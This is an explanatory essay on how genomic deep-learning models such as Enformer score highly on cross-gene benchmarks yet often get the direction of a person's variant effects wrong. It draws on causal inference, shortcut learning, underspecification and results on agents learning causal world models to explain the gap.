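# High benchmark accuracy without causal mechanism: genomic models as a case study

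## How models predict gene activity from DNA, and two ways to score them

Sequence-to-function models are neural networks that predict laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is, from DNA sequence alone. Geneticists want them mainly to work out what a change in a person's DNA does. The best-known models are good at predicting which genes are active in a tissue, but they often fail to predict the effects of DNA changes, sometimes predicting that a change raises a gene's activity when it lowers it. This gap matters to anyone who judges AI systems by benchmark scores, because researchers in this field can measure both the models' successes and their failures.

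### Genes, promoters, enhancers and variants

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. The human genome is about three billion letters long, and each person carries two copies, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, which in many cases it then uses to make a protein. Gene expression is the amount of RNA a cell makes from a gene. A person's neurons and liver cells have nearly the same DNA and differ mainly in which genes they express and how strongly.

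Much of the DNA that controls gene expression lies outside the protein recipes. Copying begins at a gene's start site, and the copying machinery assembles on the DNA immediately around it, called the promoter. Enhancers are other stretches of DNA that raise a gene's expression, often from far away. *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions* (Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 47% of well-supported enhancer–gene pairs lie within 20,000 letters of each other, and 84% within 100,000. Promoters and enhancers work through transcription factors, proteins that recognise and bind to short patterns of letters (motifs). Some transcription factors raise expression and others lower it.

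The reference genome is the standard human sequence that geneticists compare other human genomes with. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from it, most often by a single letter. More than 98% of known human variation falls outside protein-coding DNA, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). A variant there can still change gene expression if it strengthens or weakens a motif. The direction of the change depends on whether the new letter makes the transcription factor bind more or less tightly, and on whether that factor is an activator or a repressor. Weaker binding lowers expression if the factor is an activator and raises it if the factor is a repressor. A model that correctly identifies the letter as important but gets one of these two facts backwards will make a sign error, predicting that expression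 rises when it falls, or the reverse.

One real example is the variant rs11644125, which lies about 35,000 letters from the start of *NLRC5*, a gene involved in immunity to viruses. The less common letter there, a T instead of a C, is associated with lower expression of *NLRC5* in blood, probably because the T alters a motif for the transcription factor SP1.

### Training on a single genome

Most of the later tests examine Enformer, a model that researchers at DeepMind and the biotechnology company Calico released in 2021. It was trained to predict the results of laboratory assays run along the whole genome. Each assay yields a track, a series of numbers that measure, for example, how much RNA starts at each position, how open the DNA is, or how strongly a particular transcription factor binds. Enformer predicts 5,313 human tracks, of which 638 record where and how often RNA copying starts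 and serve as its measure of gene expression.

A training step begins with a window of 196,608 letters from the reference genome. The software codes each letter as four numbers, with a one in the slot for that letter and zeros elsewhere. Convolutional layers, which detect short local patterns, compress the window to 1,536 positions, each covering 128 letters. Attention layers then combine information across positions, so a promoter's prediction can reflect an enhancer 100,000 letters away. The network drops the 320 positions at each edge, which lack full context on one side, and outputs a value for every track at each of the remaining 896 positions. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty for the mismatch between predicted and measured values. For a predicted value λ and a measured value *y*, the penalty is λ − *y* ln λ plus a constant, and it is smallest when λ equals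 *y*.

The human training set held 34,021 such windows, and the team held out another 1,937 for testing. They also trained on mouse DNA, so a mouse region in the training set could nearly duplicate a human region in the test set. To prevent this, they divided both genomes into regions of a million letters and put any human and mouse regions with more than 100,000 letters of matching sequence into the same set. On the genes in the test regions, Avsec and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured expression, compared with 0.81 for the previous best model, Basenji2. They estimated from repeated experiments that measurement noise would limit even a perfect model to about 0.94.

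That is a strong result on sequence that was not in the training data. But every human window, in both training and test sets, comes from the reference genome. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) explains that the data points are therefore different regions of one genome, and the network learns from the differences between them. The network is never trained on two people's versions of the same gene, each with its own measured expression. The hope, a reasonable one, is that motif rules learned from tens of thousands of regions will also apply to a small edit in any one of them.

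Newer models read longer stretches of DNA and predict activity in finer detail, but they are trained on the same basis. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, reads a million letters at once, enough to span 465 of 471 experimentally validated enhancer–gene pairs, and predicts 5,930 human tracks, some at single-letter resolution. The measurements it trains on are still paired with the reference genome. A second training stage uses mutated sequences, but its targets are the outputs of earlier AlphaGenome networks, not measurements of what the mutations did in cells.

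### Learning from DNA alone

Developers train genomic language models on DNA sequence alone, without assay data. They either hide some of the letters and train the network to predict them from the surrounding ones, or train it to predict each letter from those before it. In both cases, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true letter, or to the true short block of letters, summed over the positions it had to predict.

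Some of these models are trained on human genetic variation. The Nucleotide Transformer, for example, was trained on 3,200 human genomes and 850 genomes from various species, according to the review *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (Dubey and Shen, 2026). These data don't record how any variant affects expression. To predict expression, researchers train another model on the language model's numerical summary of a sequence, with measured expression as the target.

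Guessing letters teaches a network only a little about gene control, plausibly for two reasons. Evolution tends to preserve a regulatory region's level of activity more than its exact letters, so many different sequences can have similar effects. The letters that matter are also sparse. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, argue that background sequence therefore dominates the training signal, and that this helps explain why letter-guessing models often learn less informative representations of human regulatory DNA than models trained on assays.

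### A separate regression for each gene

The standard point of comparison is much simpler and older. PrediXcan, a method from 2015, fits one linear equation per gene, using people whose DNA and expression researchers have both measured:

ŷ = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₘXₘ

ŷ is the person's predicted expression of the gene, relative to a baseline. Each X is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of the less common letter that the person carries at one known variant near the gene, and each β is the weight for that variant. An elastic net fits the weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero and keeps the rest stable. Suppose a gene has two variants with weights of +0.4 and −0.1. Someone with one copy of the less common letter at the first variant and two at the second has a predicted expression of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 above the baseline.

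The equation contains a list of variants, not the DNA sequence. A variant absent from the training data has no weight, so PrediXcan cannot score it, and a gene without training data has no equation. Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) therefore treat such equations as a minimum baseline, not a rival method, in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*. If a weighted list of common variants can predict some of the differences in gene activity between people, a sequence model could in principle predict at least as much.

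### Association, cause and virtual edits

A large weight in such an equation does not mean that the variant has any effect. The same is true of associations found by testing one variant at a time. An eQTL (expression quantitative trait locus) is a variant statistically associated with a gene's expression across people. Geneticists usually find one by plotting expression against the number of copies of the variant each person carries and fitting a straight line. The slope is the effect size, and its sign shows whether the variant appears to raise or lower expression.

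Nearby variants tend to pass from parent to child together, a pattern known as linkage disequilibrium. Suppose variant A changes expression by *b* units per copy and a neighbouring variant, B, has no effect. If the two are equally common and their copy numbers correlate at *r* across people, a regression on B alone gives a slope of *r* × *b*. With *r* at 0.9 and *b* at 2, B appears to add 1.8 units per copy, even though swapping B's letter in a living cell would not change expression.

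Fine-mapping tries to undo this statistically by estimating the probability that each variant in a group is the causal one. It works best where the pattern of shared inheritance is simple. Avsec and colleagues tested Enformer on eQTLs and counted a variant as causal only if this probability exceeded 0.9, which left between 166 and 2,740 variants depending on the tissue.

With a sequence-to-function model, researchers can instead make the edit in software. This is in silico mutagenesis, and the procedure is short. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, run the model on the reference sequence around a gene, replace one letter with the variant's letter, run it again, and subtract the first prediction from the second:

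predicted effect = f(edited sequence) − f(reference sequence)

A positive result means that the model predicts higher expression with the new letter. Each letter has three possible replacements, so a full Enformer window allows 589,824 edits. Running all the edits in a short stretch shows which letters the prediction depends on. The Enformer team used this method to connect rs11644125 with the SP1 motif. Sasse and colleagues applied it to the gene *DDX11* and found that Enformer's predictions for different people depended on a single variant, which fine-mapping had also picked out from its neighbours. The new letter appears to extend a motif that represses the gene.

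Larger virtual edits work the same way. Deleting a motif tests whether the prediction depends on it, and inserting the motif into many random sequences tests whether it is enough by itself to change the prediction. All of these experiments show what causes the model's output to change, but only a measurement can show whether a cell would respond the same way.

Enformer was trained on a single human genome, so it has no information about which variants people inherit together. Linkage disequilibrium therefore cannot distort its predictions the way it distorts a regression's, and Sasse and colleagues conclude that its predictions about a variant are causal claims by construction. A PrediXcan weight can be assigned to the wrong one of two neighbouring variants and still predict expression quite well, as long as the two are inherited together. Enformer cannot use that correlation to compensate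 for an effect assigned to the wrong variant.

### Reading the same table down and across

To predict expression for a particular person, Huang and colleagues insert that person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence around a gene. They do this separately for the two inherited copies and average the two predictions. Repeating it for many genes and many people fills a grid in which every cell holds a measured value and a predicted one. The numbers in this small grid are invented:

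| Measured / predicted expression | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Cross-individual score (along the row) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene A | 10 / 12 | 11 / 11 | 12 / 10 | −1 |
| Gene B | 50 / 47 | 52 / 48 | 54 / 49 | +1 |
| Gene C | 90 / 91 | 93 / 94 | 96 / 91 | 0 |
| **Cross-gene score (down the column)** | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | |

The cross-gene score uses one column. For Person 1, it correlates the measured values 10, 50 and 90 with the predictions 12, 47 and 91. A common variant replaces the person with the population average and gives the model the reference sequence. Enformer's 0.85 is also a correlation across genes, computed for each laboratory sample. The cross-individual score uses one row. For Gene A, it correlates the measured values 10, 11 and 12 with the predictions 12, 11 and 10. The model reverses the order of the three people, and the correlation is −1,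 the lowest possible. A study therefore produces one cross-gene score per person and one cross-individual score per gene.

Both scores use the Pearson correlation, which is the sum of the products of the paired deviations from their averages, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. Some studies apply the formula to ranks instead of raw values. Down a column, the genes have different promoters, enhancers and surroundings. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) point out in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* that a good result over such dissimilar sequences does not show which features the model relied on. Along a row, nearly all of the sequence is the same, so only the variants can change the prediction.

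Neither score measures whether the predicted differences are the right size. Gene B gets a perfect score of +1 even though measured expression rises by 4 from Person 1 to Person 3 and the prediction rises by only 2. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation.

### What "learning the causal mechanism" will mean

In what follows, a model has learned the causal mechanism to the extent that it predicts the direction and size of an edit's effect, including at genes it was not trained on. Sasse and colleagues recommend a similar test of direction and size for future models, checking gene by gene whether the predicted and measured effects of causal variants agree. Testing on genes outside the training set rules out memorization. A table of known variants and their measured effects would give the right answer for every variant it lists without capturing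 how genes are regulated. PrediXcan fails the requirement to predict effects at new genes by design.

This definition tests a network's behaviour and doesn't cover inner comprehension. A network that passed might represent activators and repressors much as a biologist would, or it might work in a way no biologist would recognise.

Applying it requires a trustworthy value for the true effect, and each source of such values has a weakness. Reporter assays, which measure the activity of short DNA fragments, can test thousands of edits directly, but they remove the fragment from its natural surroundings. Effect sizes from eQTL studies are subject to the linkage problem. Huang and colleagues argue that personal genomes avoid this problem, because the input contains all of a person's single-letter variants near the gene and nobody has to decide beforehand which one is causal. But people differ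 at many letters at once, and their expression also varies for reasons unrelated to nearby DNA. Even a model with every effect right would score below 1 across individuals, and if nearby variants explained little of a gene's variation in expression, the model would score only slightly above zero for that gene. A strongly negative score is harder to explain this way, since noise and missing causes pull a correlation towards zero but do not reliably reverse its sign.

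## Theory: why a high overall score need not reflect causal knowledge

Huang and colleagues found that a model can rank genes well by activity and still often get the direction of differences between people wrong. A correlation across many genes can stay high even when every prediction about how individuals differ is backwards. Theoretical work on causation and machine learning explains how a well-trained network can fail in this way.

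### How little the differences between people count

Take expression on a log scale, and write each measurement as the sum of two parts:

measured expression = gene's mean over all people + one person's deviation from that mean

A model's prediction splits the same way. Now pool every pair of a gene and a person and compute one correlation, which is an aggregate score. Each gene's deviations average to zero, so they do not correlate with the gene means. The covariance between measurement and prediction is therefore the covariance of the means plus the covariance of the deviations. If the predicted parts vary as much as the measured ones, the pooled correlation is

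r = (M × r₁ + D × r₂) / (M + D)

M is the variance of the gene means and D is the variance of the personal deviations. The correlation between predicted and measured values is r₁ for the means and r₂ for the deviations. The pooled score is the average of r₁ and r₂, weighted by M and D.

As an invented example, suppose that M is 4 and D is 0.04, with logarithms to base 2. A gene one standard deviation above the mean is then four times as active as the average gene, and a person one standard deviation above the mean for a given gene has about 15% more of that gene's RNA than the average person. Suppose also that the model predicts gene means with a correlation of 0.6.

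- If it predicts every personal deviation exactly backwards, r = (4 × 0.6 − 0.04) / 4.04 = 0.584.
- If it predicts every personal deviation exactly right, r = (4 × 0.6 + 0.04) / 4.04 = 0.604.

Correcting every person-specific prediction would raise the overall score by 0.02, as much as raising the correlation for gene means from 0.60 to 0.62. A model that predicted every gene mean perfectly but reversed every deviation from those means would score 0.98.

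The effect depends on the ratio of the two variances. If the variance between people equaled the variance between genes, at 4 each, the same two models would score −0.2 and 0.8, which would clearly distinguish them.

One person's cross-gene score behaves almost identically, since each gene contributes one large mean and one small deviation. Averaging expression over people cancels the deviations, so a comparison with population averages contains none. Sasse and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.58 for Enformer on population averages in brain tissue, and that figure would have been the same whatever the model predicted for individuals. The cross-individual scores averaged only 0.01. They are computed one gene at a time, which removes the gene means and shows how well the model predicts differences between people.

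Enformer's training loss also leaves out differences between individuals, so the model's predictions for variants are a by-product of fitting differences between regions of the genome.

### Misleading correlations across genes and across people

That by-product can be wrong even when the fit is perfect. Imagine a genome in which motif A raises a gene's expression by 3 units and motif B, which binds a repressor, lowers it by 1. Motif B has evolved only in genes whose expression A raises, and every gene has both motifs or neither. Genes with both are 2 units more active than genes with neither. A model that gives each motif a weight will fit all the genes perfectly as long as the two weights add up to 2. The true weights are +3 and −1, but +1 and +1 fit equally well.

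Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. Here the two inputs are always equal, so if both weights start at zero, they change by the same amount at each step and both settle at +1. Deleting B from the input then lowers the prediction by 1, whereas deleting it from the cell would raise expression by 1. This sign error comes from a correlation between features across genes and does not involve linkage disequilibrium.

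Real genomes are less rigid, since many motifs occur in thousands of regions and in many combinations, which gives a network a fair chance of separating their effects. Dubey and Shen attribute the models' high cross-gene scores to real regulatory rules, such as where transcription factors bind. The argument therefore implies uneven performance, with errors where features nearly always occur together or where the true cause is missing from the model. Sasse and colleagues point out that the models omit one such cause, the processing that RNA undergoes after the cell has copied it from DNA.

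They also raise the possibility that promoters largely determine which genes are active in a cell type, while long-range interactions matter more for differences between people. A network could then learn promoters correctly, without relying on a false correlation, and still learn little about the variants that distinguish one person from another.

Linkage disequilibrium varies between populations, which creates a different problem for models trained on data from many people. In the earlier calculation, the harmless variant B appeared to add 1.8 units per copy because its correlation with the causal variant was 0.9. In a population where that correlation is 0.2, B's apparent effect should be 0.4 units per copy, but an equation fitted in the first population would still use 1.8.

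In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) reported a decline of this sort after retraining Enformer on many people's genomes and expression data. The mean cross-individual correlation was 0.28 on people held out at random. It was 0.17 in Yoruba people from Nigeria, on a different set of genes for which the model had trained only on people of European ancestry. Variants absent from the training data explained only part of the loss. Across genes, the share of such variants had a correlation of −0.14 with how much of the heritable variation the model captured. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the model's failure to identify the causal variants.

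More data of the same kind would solve neither problem. We cannot distinguish the effects of variants that are always inherited together in a population by sampling more of its members, or the effects of motifs A and B by adding more genes with the same pattern.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Both problems reflect a general limit on what observation can establish. Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) divides causal questions into three levels.

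Association, written P(y | x), is what seeing one thing implies about another, such as how active genes are when their promoters contain a particular motif. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), is what happens when someone sets *x* to a value, such as how active a gene would be if a laboratory deleted the motif. A counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. An example is whether a patient who makes too little of some RNA would have made enough if she had inherited the other DNA letter at one position. Even a controlled experiment does not generally answer a counterfactual question, because nobody can observe the same patient with both letters.

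Predicting the effect of an edit is a question about intervention. Measurements along an unedited genome are associations.

Suppose researchers examine many cells and record whether the DNA around a gene is open and whether the gene is active. In these invented data, 45% of cells have open DNA and an active gene, 45% have closed DNA and an inactive gene, 5% have open DNA and an inactive gene, and 5% have closed DNA and an active gene. Among cells with open DNA, 90% therefore have an active gene.

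One possible explanation is that the DNA in each cell has a 50% chance of being open, and the gene's activity follows the DNA's state 90% of the time. Another is that the gene has a 50% chance of being active, and openness follows activity 90% of the time. Both produce exactly the same data, but they would give different results if the DNA were forced open in every cell. If openness drives activity, the gene would be active in 90% of cells. If activity drives openness, or some hidden protein controls both, the figure would stay at 50%. Observing a million more undisturbed cells would only give more precise estimates of the same four percentages.

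*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) represents a system as a set of functions, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and some random background factors. The paper proves that for almost every such system, there is another that generates identical observations but responds differently to some intervention. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible systems. More observations or computing power therefore cannot determine which system produced the data.

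Outside knowledge can remove it. If researchers know that a single measured factor *z* is the only thing that influences both *x* and *y*, and that *y* does not influence *x*, they can work out the effect of an intervention from observations alone:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Geneticists have some of this knowledge. A gene's expression does not change the DNA sequence beside it, so they can rule out reverse causation. It is harder to rule out that natural selection has put certain motifs together, so they can't be sure which of those motifs affects expression.

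Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that a system optimising any property of observed data, with no reference to the world outside those data, remains at the level of association. The theorem supports a narrower claim about data. It does not limit neural networks as such, and a network trained on the results of experiments can learn from information about interventions.

### Shortcuts and equally good models

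*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this ambiguity in trained networks. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A shortcut feature predicts the answer in the training and test data but does not cause it.

Their simplest demonstration uses images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to tell them apart and also did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separate the two classes in the original layout, so no test with that layout can show which one a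 network uses.

A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise hospitals, partly from a metal token on the scans, and used how common pneumonia was at each one in its predictions.

Motif B in the imaginary genome is also a shortcut. Testing the model on held-out genes would not expose it, because B accompanies A in those genes as well. The Enformer team kept near-duplicate sequences out of the test set, which guards against memorisation but not against shortcuts like this one. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove shortcuts, because they usually contain the same systematic relationships.

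Two runs of the same training procedure may differ, though, in whether the network takes the shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. The paper contrasts this with cases in which the training data favour the wrong rule. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. Every training run would then tend to fail in the same way, whereas runs of an underspecified procedure can score equally well on the held-out data and fail in different ways on other data.

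To test for it, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which classifiers would do best on the distorted ones. A larger type of model, pre-trained on 300 million images, had the same problem. Over 30 runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.09 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

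D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example involves linkage disequilibrium. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's DNA. Each model used a different variant to represent each cluster of linked variants. The models performed almost equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

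Predicting gene expression appears to be underspecified in the same sense. Rastogi and colleagues' retrained network performed as well as linear models on people held out at random, but the two relied on markedly different variants. Cross-individual correlations are also more consistent in strength than in direction across genomic models.

This diagnosis is somewhat encouraging, because when a problem is underspecified, a correct model may score just as well as the others, as the weights +3 and −1 do in the imaginary genome. Developers then need some further test to identify it. If the training data instead favour a wrong rule, a correct model has to score lower on the benchmark.

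### When good performance does require a causal model

Performance can still be evidence of causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that it must be, under demanding conditions. In their setting, an agent observes some features of an environment, makes one decision and receives a reward. The environment is a network of variables, each with its own direct causes.

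Local interventions then change the environment. Each one alters a single variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant, shifting it by some amount or flipping it. Interventions can also be mixed, so that each occurs with a certain probability. The agent knows which mixture is in force but cannot retrain. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who must make good decisions without first experimenting on them.

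The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward, which is true of ordinary prediction tasks. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore every change, and that the variables include all common causes. Most importantly, the agent must perform well under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including those it cannot see.

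The earlier example of open DNA shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent bets on whether the gene is active, without seeing the cell. An experimenter forces the DNA open with probability *q* and otherwise silences the gene. If openness drives activity, the gene is active with probability 0.9*q*, so the best bet changes from "inactive" to "active" when *q* passes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If activity drives openness, the probability is 0.5*q*, and "inactive" remains the better bet until *q* reaches 1. The bets of an agent that is optimal at every *q* therefore show which explanation is true, even though both fit the same observations. The general proof finds such switching points for many mixtures of interventions and works backwards from the direct causes of the reward to their causes.

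Richens and Everitt show that, for almost all environments that meet the assumptions, an optimal agent's policies determine the complete causal network upstream of the reward, including all its probabilities. If the agent falls short of the optimum by at most δ in each environment, its policies determine an approximate network, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies.

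The theorem requires success across all environments, but a high score on held-out genes covers only one, with no intervention. Richens and Everitt similarly note that even unlimited data on how features and labels occur together do not generally reveal which causes which, so a classifier trained on such data is not guaranteed to stay accurate when either changes.

A larger δ also lets weak causal links go undetected. If an edit raises expression by 0.2 in the log units used earlier and a model predicts a fall of 0.2, the squared error is 0.16, against a total variance in expression of 4.04. A tolerance that looks strict for differences between genes could therefore still allow sign errors for most variants.

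The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt argue that training across many environments creates an incentive to learn one, but no agent can do so if the training data leave the causal structure ambiguous. How close ordinary training comes to producing a causal model is an empirical question, which other researchers have studied in artificial worlds with known rules.

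The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, on the forum LessWrong, criticises the set-up for describing each intervention to the agent, when real agents have to detect changes through their senses. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned at least as much. This seems right. The post's other main objection is that the theorem is about behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct a causal network from the agent's choices, but that doesn't show that the agent contains or uses such a network. This objection counts against the phrase "world model", but it matters less for a test of whether a DNA model predicts the effects of edits, because that test is also about behaviour.

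Later work has relaxed several assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent concerned only with the next step can be optimal without knowing how likely each outcome of its actions is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, although a randomised agent yields a less accurate estimate of its world.

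The extension most relevant to benchmark scores replaces good performance on every task with good performance on average. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent that must bet on how often an action will lead to a given outcome in *n* attempts: at most *k* times, or more than *k*. If the true probability is 0.3 and *n* is 100, a competent agent changes its bet when *k* is near 30, which reveals the probability. Nayebi proves that the average error of the probabilities recovered in this way is at most about

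t/√n + δ/c

where δ is now the agent's average proportional shortfall from the best possible performance, and t and c are constants. More attempts and better bets both tighten the bound. What can be recovered is the effect of interventions, and counterfactuals remain out of reach without further assumptions.

An average score can therefore be good evidence of causal knowledge, but only if the tasks it averages depend on the effects of actions. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its tasks never test. In the numerical example at the start, gene means account for 99% of the weight in the pooled correlation, and a model can predict them well without knowing what any single edit would do.

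## Tests on real people's genomes

In 2023, two research groups ran sequence-to-function models on the genomes of hundreds of people and compared the predictions with each person's measured gene expression. The groups studied different people and tissues, and both obtained cross-individual scores that averaged about zero.

### Four models and 421 people

Huang and colleagues used data from Geuvadis, a project that measured gene expression in cell lines grown from people's white blood cells. They had full genomes for 421 of the donors: 344 of European ancestry, from Italy, Finland, Britain and Utah, and 77 Yoruba people from Nigeria. They kept only the 3,259 genes for which Geuvadis had found at least one eQTL, so every gene had statistical evidence of an effect from nearby DNA that the models could try to predict.

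The researchers tested Enformer, its predecessor Basenji2, and two smaller models, ExPecto and Xpresso. ExPecto predicts features such as how open the DNA is and which proteins bind to it, and combines them in a linear equation for expression. Xpresso predicts expression directly. All four models learned from the reference genome. For each model, the researchers chose the output that best matched the Geuvadis cells and used rank correlations to measure agreement.

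| Model | Letters it can use around a gene's start | Cross-gene score, reference sequence against median expression | Average cross-gene score, personal sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | about 197,000 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Basenji2 | 55,000 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ExPecto | 40,000 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Xpresso | 10,500 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Replacing the reference sequence with a person's own barely changed the cross-gene scores, as expected from the variance argument. The cross-individual scores were centred close to zero for all four models, and averaging the four sets of predictions improved them only slightly.

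Although the scores averaged zero, every model had some genes with strongly positive scores and others with strongly negative ones. Enformer did well on the gene *SLFN5*, but for *SNHG5* it tended to predict high expression in people who had low expression. Basenji2 and ExPecto also got the direction wrong for *SNHG5*, while Xpresso, which had the lowest cross-gene score of the four models, got it right. Such disagreements between models were common. Huang and colleagues concluded that genes with reversed predictions are not inherently harder to model, and that the errors come from noise in the effects that such models assign to variants.

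The four models differed less in how strongly their predictions correlated with a gene's expression than in whether the correlation was positive or negative. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models often identify which variants affect expression without correctly predicting whether they raise or lower it.

Part of that agreement can come from how people inherit DNA rather than from what the models have learned. Suppose one variant strongly affects a gene, and people always inherit twenty harmless neighbouring variants along with it. If a model assigned random effects to all twenty-one, its predictions would rise or fall exactly in step with the causal variant, so they would correlate strongly with expression, though in a random direction. The same would be true of any other random model, so two models can agree on the strength of the correlation without having learned which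 variant matters. To rule this out, researchers need to run a model with random weights on the same gene for comparison, as the second group did.

### Brain tissue from 839 people

Sasse and colleagues used data from ROSMAP, two long-running American studies of ageing that had sequenced the genomes of 839 people and measured gene expression in their cerebral cortex. They ran Enformer on each person's two copies of the DNA around 6,825 genes. The scores averaged 0.01 and ranged from −0.76 to 0.84.

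To judge whether Enformer's correlation for a gene was stronger than chance, they gave every variant that people carried near the gene a random weight, added up the weights for each person, and correlated the totals with measured expression. They repeated this 50 times for each gene to estimate how strong a correlation random weights tend to produce. Enformer's correlation was significantly stronger than this for 598 genes, about 9% of those tested. It was negative for 195 of the 598 (33%), including *GSTM3*, which had a correlation of −0.49.

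That leaves 403 of the 598 genes with the right direction. Random guessing would get about 299 right, with a standard deviation of 12, so 403 is more than eight standard deviations above chance. Neighbouring genes can share variants, which makes the true uncertainty larger, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Enformer had learned something about direction, but it still reversed one in three of the genes where its predictions carried a detectable signal, and users cannot tell from a prediction alone whether it is reversed.

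Enformer did worse on 184 genes for which earlier fine-mapping had identified a causal variant. It predicted the wrong direction for 80 of them (43%). Random guessing would get about 92 wrong, give or take 7, so this result is only weak evidence that Enformer does better than chance on these genes.

Sasse and colleagues also checked whether their own analysis choices had caused the problem. The single most relevant brain track gave results similar to those from a weighted combination of all 5,313 human tracks. Averaging predictions over slightly shifted sequences and both DNA strands left the direction unchanged in about 96% of the significant cases.

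They then trained a much simpler network on the reference genome, with one convolutional layer and an input of 40,001 letters. On population averages it scored 0.57, almost the same as Enformer's 0.58, and it had the same trouble with direction when they tested it on 190 people. Enformer's particular architecture is therefore unlikely to be the cause. The training recipe, which both networks share, is a better candidate. (The group went on to trace the errors to individual variants.)

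In *Current approaches to genomic deep learning*, a commentary published alongside the two studies, Tang, Toneyan and Koo (2023) concluded that this weakness limits the models' usefulness for personalised medicine.

### How much is there to predict?

A low score is only a failure if a higher one was possible, which is why both groups compared the networks with PrediXcan-style equations.

If such an equation predicts expression in people whose data were not used to fit it, nearby DNA must contain at least that much information about expression. The equation's score is therefore a lower bound on what the best possible model could achieve, which may be higher because the equation ignores rare variants and interactions between common ones.

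Sasse and colleagues used PrediXcan equations that other researchers had fitted to brain samples from GTEx, a project that measures gene expression in dozens of human tissues. Neither PrediXcan nor Enformer had been trained on data from the ROSMAP participants. For the 1,570 genes that had equations, PrediXcan made significant predictions for 921 and Enformer for 162. The mean correlation was 0.26 for PrediXcan and 0.02 for Enformer. All of PrediXcan's significant predictions were in the right direction.

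A correlation of 0.26 is modest, equivalent to about 7% of the variance in expression, but it shows that Enformer was missing predictive information. That information was available in Enformer's input. Huang and colleagues fitted their equations only to common variants inside Enformer's input window and tested them on people left out of the fitting. The equations still explained much more of the variation between people than any of the four networks did.

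The comparison is unfair in one respect, because PrediXcan learns from many people's expression of the same gene and the networks do not. The lower bound therefore shows that DNA contains at least this much information about expression, but not whether any network could learn it from one reference genome. Several groups have since retrained networks on many people's genomes.

### Noise, low heritability and missing variants

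Could noisy data explain the results? Write a person's measured expression as the sum of a part that nearby DNA determines and a remainder. The remainder includes measurement error, the effects of age, illness and environment, and the influence of distant DNA. If it is unrelated to the model's predictions, then

cross-individual score = ρ × h

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and the part that nearby DNA determines. The factor h is the square root of heritability, which is that part's share of the total variance. A perfect model has ρ = 1, so it scores h.

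For a gene with a heritability of 10%, even a perfect model would score only 0.32, and at 1% it would score 0.1. So low heritability does explain why nobody should expect scores near 1 for most genes. This limit also makes Enformer's best results look better. For *DDX11*, which has a heritability of about 80%, Enformer scored 0.85 out of a possible 0.89.

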